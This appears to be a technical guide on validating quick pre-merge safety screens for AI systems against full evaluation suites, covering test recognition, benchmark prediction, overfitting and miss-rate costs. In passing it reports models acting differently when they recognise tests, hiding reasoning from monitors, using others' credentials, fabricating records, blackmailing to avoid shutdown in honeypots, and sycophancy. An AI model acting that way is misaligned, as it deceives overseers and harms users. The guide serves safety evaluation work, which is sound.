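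Suppose a system fails on 6% of the requests it takes as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the suite's items as tests, its measured failure rate is 5.2%. A new version fails on 7.5% of the requests it takes as real, but it recognises 60% of the items as tests, so its measured rate is 4.2%. The suite shows a one-point improvement, while the failure rate on users' real requests rises by up to 1.5 points.

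Counting how often a model mentions a test only partly measures how often it recognises one. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Such mentions may also become less useful as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

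*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings from 凤凰网, reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, and that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. If a new version mentions tests less often than the old one, it may have become worse at recognising them or may just write down less of its reasoning.

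Evidence from real use is the best check on the full suite. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and fabricating records without telling the user. If its privacy rules allow, a smaller team can at least compare its suite's failure rate with the rate in a sample of real conversations on the same subjects.

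### Whether a short screen is easier to recognise

If a model recognises the quick screen more often than the full suite, the screen may miss regressions that the suite catches. Take the system from the last example, but suppose both versions recognise 60% of the screen's items and 20% of the suite's. The same change raises the measured failure rate from 5.2% to 6.4% on the suite and from 3.6% to 4.2% on the screen. With a one-point margin on both tests, the change fails the suite but passes the screen.

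No one appears to have published a measurement of whether this happens, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A screen often consists of blunt, famous or repetitive requests with no context, many of which a model may have seen during training. A long, realistic scenario can look more like ordinary work.

But a longer test also gives the model more opportunities to detect signs of a test. Infobae lists the clues that OpenAI's stronger models pick up, such as inconsistent answers from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Even scenarios built from real conversations can contain such clues, and newer models may detect them where older ones did not. Hsu and Arnesen's high recognition rates came from long agent tasks. A single blunt question has no simulated tools to reveal that it is a test, and real users send blunt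 questions too.

To measure the difference on its own system, a team could run 200 items from the screen, 200 from the suite and 200 real requests on similar subjects through the old and new versions, and count how often the written reasoning mentions a test. Because a model can detect a test without mentioning it, the team could also repeat some of the items with an added sentence giving the right or wrong purpose of the test, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If that sentence changes the screen's failure rate much more than the suite's, the screen's results depend more on the purpose the model infers, and the team should rewrite the screen's items to look more like its users' requests.

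## When a validated screen stops predicting

A validation study shows how well a screen predicted full-suite results for the system versions in that study. Later versions may differ so much that the relationship no longer holds. The team may also improve the system's results on the screen's items without making it safer elsewhere.

### New models outside the range of the old ones

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from a few items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for 83 to 448 models. Every method had full results for some models (source models) and estimated the scores of the others (target models) from 50 items each.

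In one test, the researchers chose 75% of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets, so the two groups were alike. In the other, they used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, which resembles a developer testing a new model that beats all its predecessors. The researchers ran each test 100 times. The table gives the average error of six of the methods, in percentage points.

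| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with a fitted formula | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with a fitted formula | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points (weighted average) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (combined version) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
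| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The fitted formula is a statistical regression that weights each item so that the weighted results come close to the source models' full scores. When the targets resembled the sources, the formula cut the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. When the targets were stronger, its error was 13.6 points, almost three times that of the plain average, and using four times as many items barely helped.

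One reason is that such a formula pulls its estimates towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models average 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points. Much of the difference between a measured score and 50% is then luck, so the most accurate formula for these models puts its estimate only 56% of the way from 50% to the measured score. For a target model with a true score of 85%, the formula would estimate about 70% on average.

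The formula also gives no weight to items that every source model failed, because those items don't help tell the source models apart. A stronger model therefore gets no credit for passing such items, however many are added.

The plain average avoids both problems because it uses nothing from the source models. Its error depends only on the number of items and the target's score. For a model that scores 80%, 50 randomly chosen items give a standard error of 5.7 points and an average error of about 4.5 points, whether or not any earlier model scored that high.

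### Correcting a random sample with past results

Only one method had a lower average error than the plain average on stronger targets. It is called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Run the new model on a random sample of items and take its average score.
2. Predict the new model's result on every item in the benchmark from the source models' results on that item. The program learns how to do this from the sample, where it knows the new model's real results.
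3. Use the predictions to check whether the sample is easier or harder than the whole benchmark, and adjust the average to allow for this.

Zhang and colleagues' formula simplifies to:

estimate = sample average + (average prediction over all items − average prediction over the sample)

Suppose a new version fails 16 of 200 random safety items, or 8%. Past results predict a failure rate of 6.5% on those 200 items and 5% on the full suite, so the sample seems to be 1.5 points harder than the suite. Subtracting those 1.5 points from 8% gives a corrected estimate of 6.5% for the full suite.

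If every prediction is three points too low, both averages in the brackets fall by three points and the correction stays the same. If the predictions are useless and give the same number for every item, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't push it consistently in one direction, provided that the sample is random and not tiny.

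The gain depends on how well the predictions correlate with the new model's real results. When the sample is a small part of the suite, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error by about 29%, and one of 0.5 reduces it by 13%. On the benchmarks, AIPW reduced the average error by 30% for similar targets and 13% for stronger ones.

A pre-merge check that gives both versions the same items already makes a simple form of this correction. Suppose the old version's results serve as the predictions, and that version failed 5% of the full suite and 13 of the 200 shared items (6.5%). If the new version fails 16 of those 200 items (8%), adding the 1.5-point increase to the old suite rate gives an estimated suite rate of 6.5% for the new version. In a hybrid screen, this estimate is valid only for the randomly chosen part.

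Running more items is often a better use of effort than any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain random sample of twice the size, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger targets, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 points with AIPW on 50 items. The averages don't quite support it for similar targets, where three methods using 50 items had lower errors than the 3.3 points for 100 random items.

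### The same failure in a later study

Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, which picks informative items and then fits a formula to them. They used 30 source models and 10% of the items on seven benchmarks. When the target models were similar to the source models, the method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. When the sources came from the weakest half of the models and the targets from the strongest 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample and 2.9 for AIPW.

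The method also got worse at ranking. It put about 8% of pairs of similar models in the wrong order, but 24% of pairs of stronger ones. The random sample misordered about 12% in both cases.

Prediction errors were much smaller for models from an unfamiliar developer than for models with an unfamiliar level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole model family, such as Meta's Llama, out of the sources and used it as the target, the average error stayed at 1.5 points. The earlier test of BenchPress on newer models suggested that predictions can also remain useful for later releases. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that one rule for choosing whole benchmarks still ranked at or near the top of those tested when the targets were later models, although a rule can keep its rank even if its errors grow.

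A validated screen suits pre-merge checks fairly well, because successive versions of a system usually have similar scores. Relying on it becomes risky when a version falls outside the range of the earlier ones.

### What carries over to safety

All these results come from capability tests. A random sample of safety items would still give an unbiased estimate of the suite's failure rate, whatever the earlier versions were like. But we can only infer that fitted formulas would fail as badly on safety scores. A more capable model isn't always safer or less safe than its predecessors, so its safety score could still fall within the range of earlier scores.

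A safety check can be worryingly wrong about a version much less safe than any before it. Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their formula tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models, so a similar formula for safety might make a very unsafe version look safer than it is.

The effect could be large. Suppose the true effects of a team's past changes had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the screen measures each effect with a standard error of 1 point. The most accurate formula for those changes multiplies every measured rise in the failure rate by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2. If a new change raises the failure rate by five points, the formula's estimate will average one point, so the change could easily pass with a one-point margin. The raw difference between the two versions would almost certainly exceed that margin.

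A fitted formula gives no weight to items that every earlier version passed, so if a new version starts to explain how to build a bomb, the estimate may not change. Fitted formulas can help track a long-term trend, but a team shouldn't use one to decide whether a change passes. It should use the raw difference on shared items, along with any new failures on items the system has always passed.

### Getting better at the screen alone

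A screen can also lose its value through repeated use. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally safe wordings of a system prompt, and each screen result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of the 20 will appear to reduce the failure rate by about 1.3 points, but the full suite would show no improvement.

Repeated attempts can also get a bad change through. If the screen catches a particular safety regression 80% of the time, an engineer who resubmits the change with cosmetic edits has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts, assuming independent errors. Repeating the same items makes the errors less independent, so the real chance is probably lower. The team should still count attempts, and send a change to the full suite if it passes only after being flagged twice.

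Machine-learning researchers have long worried about using test data repeatedly to choose models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of an analysis. Once people choose models by their test results, those models are no longer independent of the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives tuning a model's settings as a common example of this reuse.

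The evidence is mixed on how much harm this does. On Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, entrants can submit many models and see a public score for each, based on part of the test data. The final ranking uses data for which they haven't seen scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that the two sets of scores often show significant overfitting, meaning that a model does better on the reused data than on fresh data. *The Ladder* (2015) cites many complaints from entrants about inflated public scores.

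Later work was more reassuring. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an analysis of Kaggle's classification contests that found no significant overfitting of this kind. Researchers also built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that had been reused for years. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), scores generally fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones. The paper's explanation is that the models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing the same number of unrelated models.

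A safety screen has less protection against overfitting than those benchmarks. At the same failure rate, the score on a 300-item screen varies by chance about 13 times as much as a score on ImageNet's 50,000-image test set. *The Benchmark Lottery* also cites evidence that overfitting is much harder when each item has many possible labels, whereas a safety item usually has two. Engineers can also read the failed items and write a prompt that fixes only those failures.

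### Training that improves the test result

Training on material that resembles a test can have a much larger effect than choosing between prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a chance to act unethically. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of honeypot.

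The researchers generated new scenarios structured like those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on these near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

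Training on a very different set of data, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. A team that used the honeypots as its screen couldn't have told the two models apart.

The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypot-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also describes, may have improved its results too.

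It is hard to predict which training will carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs improved results on tests that looked nothing like the training material. The benefit lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial and final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, and it tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

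Training on a known weakness can still be the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals). The team should then keep the test items related to that weakness as a check that the fix still works, but stop using them to predict the full suite.

### Changes that call for a new validation

The triggers below are inferences from this evidence rather than an established standard.

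| Trigger | Why the old results may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Item weights and difficulties come from a different model | Drop fitted formulas and repeat the planted regressions on the new model |
| New training method | Training may improve the screen's items and little else | Run both tests before and after training, and compare the changes in each category |
| New tools | A chat-only screen doesn't test what the system does with them | Add tool-using items to both tests, then plant regressions that involve the tools |
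| New judge | The margin and the pass mark depend on its labels | Relabel the stored answers from the last validation and recalculate the results |
| New full suite | The screen now has a different result to predict | Rerun the suite on the changes from the last validation |

Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports the trigger for tools. Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 for tasks that involved using tools. A chat-only screen could easily have missed the problem.

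A change in the training method or the judge is also a good reason to revalidate the screen. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that further training on harmless data can make a model look either safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Training a model to give yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers can damage its ability to write coherent longer ones, and a safety benchmark may then give misleading results. The paper recommends always measuring perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text and is often high for garbled text.

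If a model learns from a judge's labels, the team should test it with a different judge. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, and had each score only the models trained on the other's labels, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

A new base model creates the most work, because the team can't reuse old weakened versions of the system. The team should save how it made each planted regression, such as which safety paragraph it deleted, and make the same change to the new system. It then has to run the full suite to confirm that each change still makes the system less safe, since a better model may behave well without that paragraph.

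Twenty confirmed regressions are enough for a first check. If the screen's sensitivity is still 90%, it will miss five or more of them only about 4% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, it will miss at least five about 76% of the time. Even if the screen misses fewer than five, confirming 90% sensitivity takes a larger study. Until then, the team should send more of the changes that pass the screen to the full suite, especially those that affect whatever is new.

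### Rotating items and holding some back

Before building the screen, the team can set aside a random 1,000 of the suite's 4,000 items. It should run these only as part of the full suite and keep them and any close copies out of the training data. Engineers should see only the total result. Someone outside the engineering team can read the individual failures and report any serious ones without revealing the exact prompts. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a similar precaution. That work aimed partly to see whether safety methods Claude developed would work on evaluations it hadn't seen during the research.

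The screen can draw on the other 3,000 items. If it ran 215 fixed items and 85 rotating ones each working day, the team would use the whole pool in 33 working days and could then reshuffle the rotating items. Engineers will eventually see every item in the pool, so the team would still need the held-back set.

Limiting what engineers learn from each run also helps. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites theoretical work showing that a reused test stays reliable longer if people check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore the models that don't. A team could show engineers the failed items from the fixed part, which they need for debugging, but only a pass or a flag for the rotating part.

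### Tracking the gap

Tuning can build up too slowly to notice in any single change. For example, if each of 100 merges improves the fixed items by 0.03 points and does nothing else, the system seems to improve steadily, gaining three points on those items, but hardly changes on the held-back ones. The team should therefore compare each new full run with the version it validated.

| Full run | Failures on 215 fixed items | Failures on 1,000 held-back items |
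|---|---|---|
| At validation | 13 (6.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Three months later | 9 (4.2%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| Six months later | 5 (2.3%) | 51 (5.1%) |

The two rates can differ at the start because the fixed items aren't a random sample, so the relevant figure is the change in the gap between them, which is 3.8 points. If results changed on 12 fixed items and 41 held-back items over the six months, the standard error of that change is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The starting figure has to come from a fresh run made after the team chose the items. Otherwise, items chosen partly because they happened to fail would seem to improve even if the model hadn't changed.

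The team can use the random audit of passed changes to look for sudden shifts. For each audited change, it subtracts the rise on the full suite from the rise on the screen, then compares the average difference with that for passed changes in the validation study. Including flagged changes would distort the average, since the screen flags some of them only because it overestimates the rise.

If these differences have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.2 points. An alarm set at 0.6 points from the validation figure would go off by chance about 0.3% of the time. If the screen started to understate every rise by an extra point, the alarm would go off about 98% of the time. But collecting 25 audits takes three months at 100 a year, which is another reason to revalidate as soon as one of the triggers occurs.

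When the gap has clearly moved, the team should replace the fixed items with ones that engineers haven't worked on and recheck the screen's sensitivity. It should run the old and new items on the same version of the system at least once, so that it doesn't mistake a difference between the sets for a change in the system.

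## How many misses to accept from a pre-merge check

Each team has to set its own acceptable false-negative rate, based on how much its tests cost to run, what share of its changes are safety regressions, and how much harm a missed one would do. A team that can't accept any misses has to run the full suite on every change, but a fairly crude screen may do well where bad changes are easily undone.

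### Deriving a limit from costs

Let F be the cost of a full run, s the cost of the screen, q the share of changes that the screen flags, π the share that are regressions, β the false-negative rate, and M the average cost of a miss. A team that runs the full suite on every change pays F per change. If it screens first and runs the full suite only on flagged changes, its average cost per change is:

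s + qF + πβM

Screening first is cheaper when this total is less than F, which means:

β < (F(1 − q) − s) / (πM)

The numerator is what the team saves on testing an average change, and the denominator is what it would lose on an average change if the screen missed every regression.

In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, q is 6.5% and π is 2%. If a full run costs $500 and the screen costs $5, screening first saves $462.50 per change. If a miss costs $100,000, the limit on the false-negative rate is about 23%, so a screen with a rate of 20% is just acceptable. If a miss costs $1 million, the limit falls to 2.3%, and the same screen's rate is far too high.

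F should include the cost of delaying engineers' work as well as the cost of computing. If those delays raise F from $500 to $2,000, the limit for a miss that costs $1 million rises to about 9%.

If a miss costs only $10,000, the formula gives a limit of 231%. No screen can miss more than 100% of regressions, so this means that even a screen that missed all of them would cost less than running the full suite on every change. It doesn't mean that the screen is worth running. To find that out, the team has to compare the screen with having no pre-merge test at all. The screen is worth running if the regressions it catches would have cost more than the testing does:

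π(1 − β)M > s + qF

Here the testing costs $37.50 per change. With a 20% false-negative rate, the screen prevents an average loss of $160 per change if a miss costs $10,000, but only $16 if a miss costs $1,000. Together, the two formulas imply that this screen is the cheapest of the three options when a miss costs between about $2,300 and $116,000.

Money is a poor measure of some harms. A team's estimate of M can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes the limit wrong by the same factor. The team also keeps the savings from testing less, while its users bear much of the harm, so an estimate based on refunds and legal fees would leave out most of the harm.

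When misses can cause injuries or deaths, it is more honest to limit their number directly. Suppose a team has 200 regressions a year, one in ten of those the check misses reaches users, and the team will accept at most one miss reaching users a year. The false-negative rate can then be at most 1 / (200 × 0.1), or 5%.

### What happens after a miss

The cost of a miss depends mostly on which later check catches it. Suppose a team merges forty changes a day and runs the full suite every night. If the nightly run fails, the team can find the bad change by repeatedly halving the batch, which takes up to six more full runs and costs up to $3,000. Including an engineer's time, the miss might cost $5,000.

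A regression that reaches users might cost $1 million. If the nightly run catches nine misses in ten before release, the average miss costs $104,500, nearly all of it from the one in ten that reaches users. The team would gain more from releasing only versions that have passed a nightly run than from building a better screen. A miss would then cost about $5,000, and the limit on the acceptable miss rate would be well over 100%, even after adding $12.50 per change for the nightly run.

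In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after catching a problem late but before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) says the model was less honest about its steps than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost its planned October release, but the public never used the model.

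*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a miss that reached users, though it affected code quality rather than safety. Anthropic had added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, to keep answers short. The change passed several weeks of internal testing and every evaluation the team had chosen, and Anthropic shipped it on April 16, 2026. When users complained of worse results, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20. A pre-merge safety check has to prevent similar misses, where a small prompt edit causes a regression that only a broader set of tests detects.

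A second fault lasted longer, from March 26 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Anthropic had changed how Claude Code handled old reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a bug made the tool discard reasoning on every later turn, so it became forgetful. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed the bug, which appeared only in those resumed sessions.

A quick screen that perfectly predicted the full suite would still have passed the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, because none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update made the model too eager to please users, including by validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the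 model was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release, and the withdrawal took about another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A team can lower M by releasing changes gradually, as Anthropic now plans to do for Claude Code changes that might make the model less capable. If a version first goes to 5% of users and the team finds the regression then, a $1 million miss might cost about $50,000, which raises the limit from 2.3% to 46%. This works only if the team measures the right thing during the trial. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the update, which helped persuade the company to release it.

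### How misses add up

A small chance of a miss on each change becomes a large one over many changes. If 2% of changes are regressions and the screen misses 20% of those, each change has a 0.4% chance of being a missed regression. Over 250 changes, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰, or 63%. A team that makes forty changes a day would reach 250 in just over six working days. To keep the chance of a miss over those 250 changes below 5%, the screen would need a false-negative rate of about 1%.

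Running the full suite often limits how many misses build up. If it runs nightly, about 15% of nights would have at least one new miss for it to find. If it runs weekly, 55% of weeks would, and engineers might already have built several days of work on the bad version.

Changes that each count as harmless can also add up. With a margin of one percentage point, twenty changes that each raise the unsafe rate by 0.3 points would all pass, but together they would raise it by six points. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. This is another reason to compare each full run with a fixed older version as well as with the previous night's run.

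### Choosing the pass mark

A team can reduce misses while keeping the same test items by setting the screen to flag smaller measured rises, but the screen will then also flag more harmless changes.

The table shows this trade-off for the earlier screen, which has a standard error of one point. That is typical for 300 items if 3% of the results differ between the two versions. As before, half the regressions are 1.4-point rises and half are three-point rises. The harmless changes have no effect. The last two columns give the total cost of screening, full runs and misses for 10,000 changes at the earlier prices. Running the full suite on every change would cost $5 million.

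| Pass mark (points) | False-negative rate | Harmless changes flagged | Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 50% | $2.7 million | $3.4 million |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 1.0 | 18% | 16% | $1.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 1.5 | 30% | 7% | $1.1 million | $6.5 million |
| 2.0 | 44% | 2% | $1.1 million | $9.1 million |

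A pass mark of about 1.5 points is best when a miss costs $10,000. If a miss costs $100,000, the best mark is near zero, even though the screen will then flag half the harmless changes.

That calculation assumes that every flag leads to a full run, but engineers may start ignoring flags if nearly all of them are false. At a pass mark of 0.5 points, only about 6% of flags are correct. If engineers dismiss 30% of flags without a full run, whether or not the flags are correct, the share of regressions that get merged rises from 10% to 37%. That is worse than the 30% that would get merged with a mark of 1.5 points and no dismissals. The simplest remedy is to start the full run automatically and not let the author of a change cancel it.

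A second screen on borderline changes can also limit false alarms. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the general idea as using the expensive test where a cheap signal is uncertain. Suppose any change with a measured rise of at least 0.5 points is tested on another 300 items for $5, and the team flags it if the two results average at least one point. If the two screens' errors are independent, this flags about 7% of harmless changes, the same as a single screen with a 1.5-point threshold, but cuts the false-negative rate from 30% to about 17%. About a third of changes need the second screen, so it adds about $1.60 to the average cost per change.

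### Different limits for different harms

An average harm per miss makes little sense when one miss means a rude answer and another means instructions for a weapon. The team can apply the same formula to each category separately.

Suppose 200 of the suite's 4,000 items test for help with weapons that could kill many people. Running those items costs about $25. If one change in 1,000 causes a regression in this category and a miss costs $50 million, never testing for it would cost an average of $50,000 per change. Screening first would save at most $25 per change, so it makes sense only if the screen's false-negative rate is below 0.05%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 6,000 confirmed regressions with no misses.

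No team will have that many regressions, so it makes sense to run all 200 items on every change, which costs $250,000 a year. The team can then use the screen for categories where it can accept some misses and has enough regressions to measure how many the screen misses.

### What software teams accept

Large software companies face a similar choice because they can't run every test on every code change. They have measured their misses on a scale that no safety team is likely to match.

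Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a program that learns from past code changes to predict which tests are most likely to fail on a new one, and runs only those. The company requires it to catch at least one failing test for more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The program runs a third of the tests that depend on the changed code, and it doubled the efficiency of Facebook's testing infrastructure. Engineers retrain it regularly as the code changes.

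*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler rule, which is to run only the tests within a set number of dependency links of the changed code. The study started from the observation that most tests never fail. Over a month, only about 1.2% of about 5.5 million test targets at Google (a target is one test or a group of tests) detected a genuine fault or a fix. In a simulation, a limit of ten links saved 42% of resources and a limit of six saved 55%, and neither missed any faults or fixes.

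The researchers chose the ten-link limit using data from the same month, so a later month would have been a harder test. The result for six links is also difficult to reconcile with their finding that most genuine changes in test results occurred at five to ten links.

Google has since measured a much higher miss rate, in work meant to find faults sooner in code that engineers had already merged. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of data with about 20,000 distinct faulty changes. Running the 25% of tests most likely to fail caught 85% of those changes. A random 25% still caught 56%, because some faulty changes break many tests at once. The median time to detect a fault fell from 107 minutes to 37.

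The next table compares these results with those of T-Technologies, a company whose largest code repositories can receive 100 changes a day. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's selected tests finished 5.9 times as fast as before.

| Source | Tests run | Misses | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | About 33% | Under 0.1% of faulty changes | Exhaustive tests before deployment |
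| Kondareddy and colleagues, Google | 25% | 15% of faulty changes | A comprehensive run, which usually shows the failure within 1–2 hours of the merge |
| Plyusnin and colleagues, T-Technologies | 15% | Under 5% of failing tests | A nightly full run |

Google can tolerate a 15% miss rate because a missed fault goes undetected only until the next comprehensive run. At Facebook, a missed fault enters the shared code and disrupts other engineers' work. Google's task was also harder, because its faulty changes had already passed a round of tests before merging, which had presumably caught the easiest faults.

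All these companies deal with flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code. Leong, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google*, found that only 9.8% of observed changes in test results were genuine. Removing the flaky results cut the share of code changes that appeared to alter a test's result from 3.8% to 1.4%, and made the selection method they were testing look much better. A full suite's false alarms can make a safety screen look worse in the same way. Facebook repeatedly retries failed tests when it collects training data, and T-Technologies filters out unstable tests.

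A newer method avoids the problem by not using past failures. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) trained a program on records of which tests engineers had edited alongside which code. It found failures nearly as well as programs trained on past failures. A safety team with few known regressions could try something similar by recording which test items its engineers add when they edit each tool or section of a prompt.

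### Where the comparison with software breaks down

These low miss rates depend on advantages that a safety team usually lacks. Software companies can trace which tests depend on the changed code and safely skip the rest. A safety team can't skip any item on this basis, because one new sentence in a system prompt could affect the answer to any item in the suite.

The selected software tests come unchanged from the full run, so selection can cause a miss only by leaving out a test that would have failed. A safety screen with weaker attacks or shorter conversations than the full suite can miss a regression even on the requests it includes.

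Retrying failures is much more dangerous in safety testing than in ordinary software testing. Engineers can reasonably suspect the test when it fails one time in ten on the same code, but a system that gives a harmful answer one time in ten is at fault, and rerunning the request until it passes would hide a real failure. A safety team should retry after a timeout or a judge's mistake, but otherwise repeat a failed item only to measure how often it fails.

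Facebook requires its program to miss no more than 0.1% of regressions. To show with 95% confidence that its own screen meets that limit, a team would need to test it on about 3,000 confirmed regressions without a miss. Engineers can restore old code after a miss, but that won't take back a dangerous answer someone has already used.

Some changes never go through a merge. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right place on Monday. The model's supplier then updates it without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. A pre-merge check would not run, because nobody at the customer's company proposed a change. A scheduled full run would have a good chance of catching the drop.

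Published false-negative rates for AI developers' quick safety screens are hard to find, although some developers may have measured them internally. Developers' public reports also leave out more basic details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found gaps in every report it compared, including missing examples of test material and incomplete accounts of how testers drew out the models' abilities.

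Studies of merge checks for AI applications give only limited evidence. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers planted two kinds of bad prompt edit in a support-ticket application, and the check blocked both on each of two ticket datasets. But one kind cut policy compliance by more than 90 percentage points, which almost any test would detect. Even if the four cases were independent, catching all four is consistent with a check that catches as few as 40% of bad edits.

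### A policy for one team

Suppose a team runs a general-purpose assistant and makes 10,000 changes a year, with the same suite, prices and 300-item hybrid screen as in the earlier examples. The team decides in advance which changes to test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of regression tests whenever the supplier, model version, prompt templates, search ranking or main document collection changes. The team adopts that list of triggers and adds changes to tools and content filters. Its written policy follows.

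1. **Pass mark.** We run the screen on the old and new versions. We flag a change if the number of unsafe answers rises by five or more on the 75 informative items or by four or more on the 85 rotating items. We also flag it if two or more of the ten quota items in any category become unsafe.
2. **Critical harms.** We run all 200 critical items from the full suite on every change. One newly unsafe answer blocks the merge until a safety reviewer has read it.
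3. **Limits by category.** The screen has to meet the limits in the table below. Until it does, we audit 10% of passed changes instead of 3%.
4. **Escalation.** Every flag starts a full run automatically, and we reject the change if that run finds a regression. Only the head of safety can overrule a flag, and has to give the reason in writing. If a change falls one item short of the limit on the informative or rotating items, a reviewer reads the new failures and can order a full run. A change that passes after two flags also gets a full run.
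5. **Audits.** A program selects 3% of passed changes at random for a full run. Nobody can replace a selected change with another.
6. **Full runs.** We run the full suite every night, including nights when we have merged nothing. We release only versions that have passed, and send each one to 5% of users for two days first. If a run fails, we find the change responsible and undo it before trying to fix it. We also compare every nightly run with the version from the start of the quarter, and stop releases if the unsafe rate has risen by more than one point since then.
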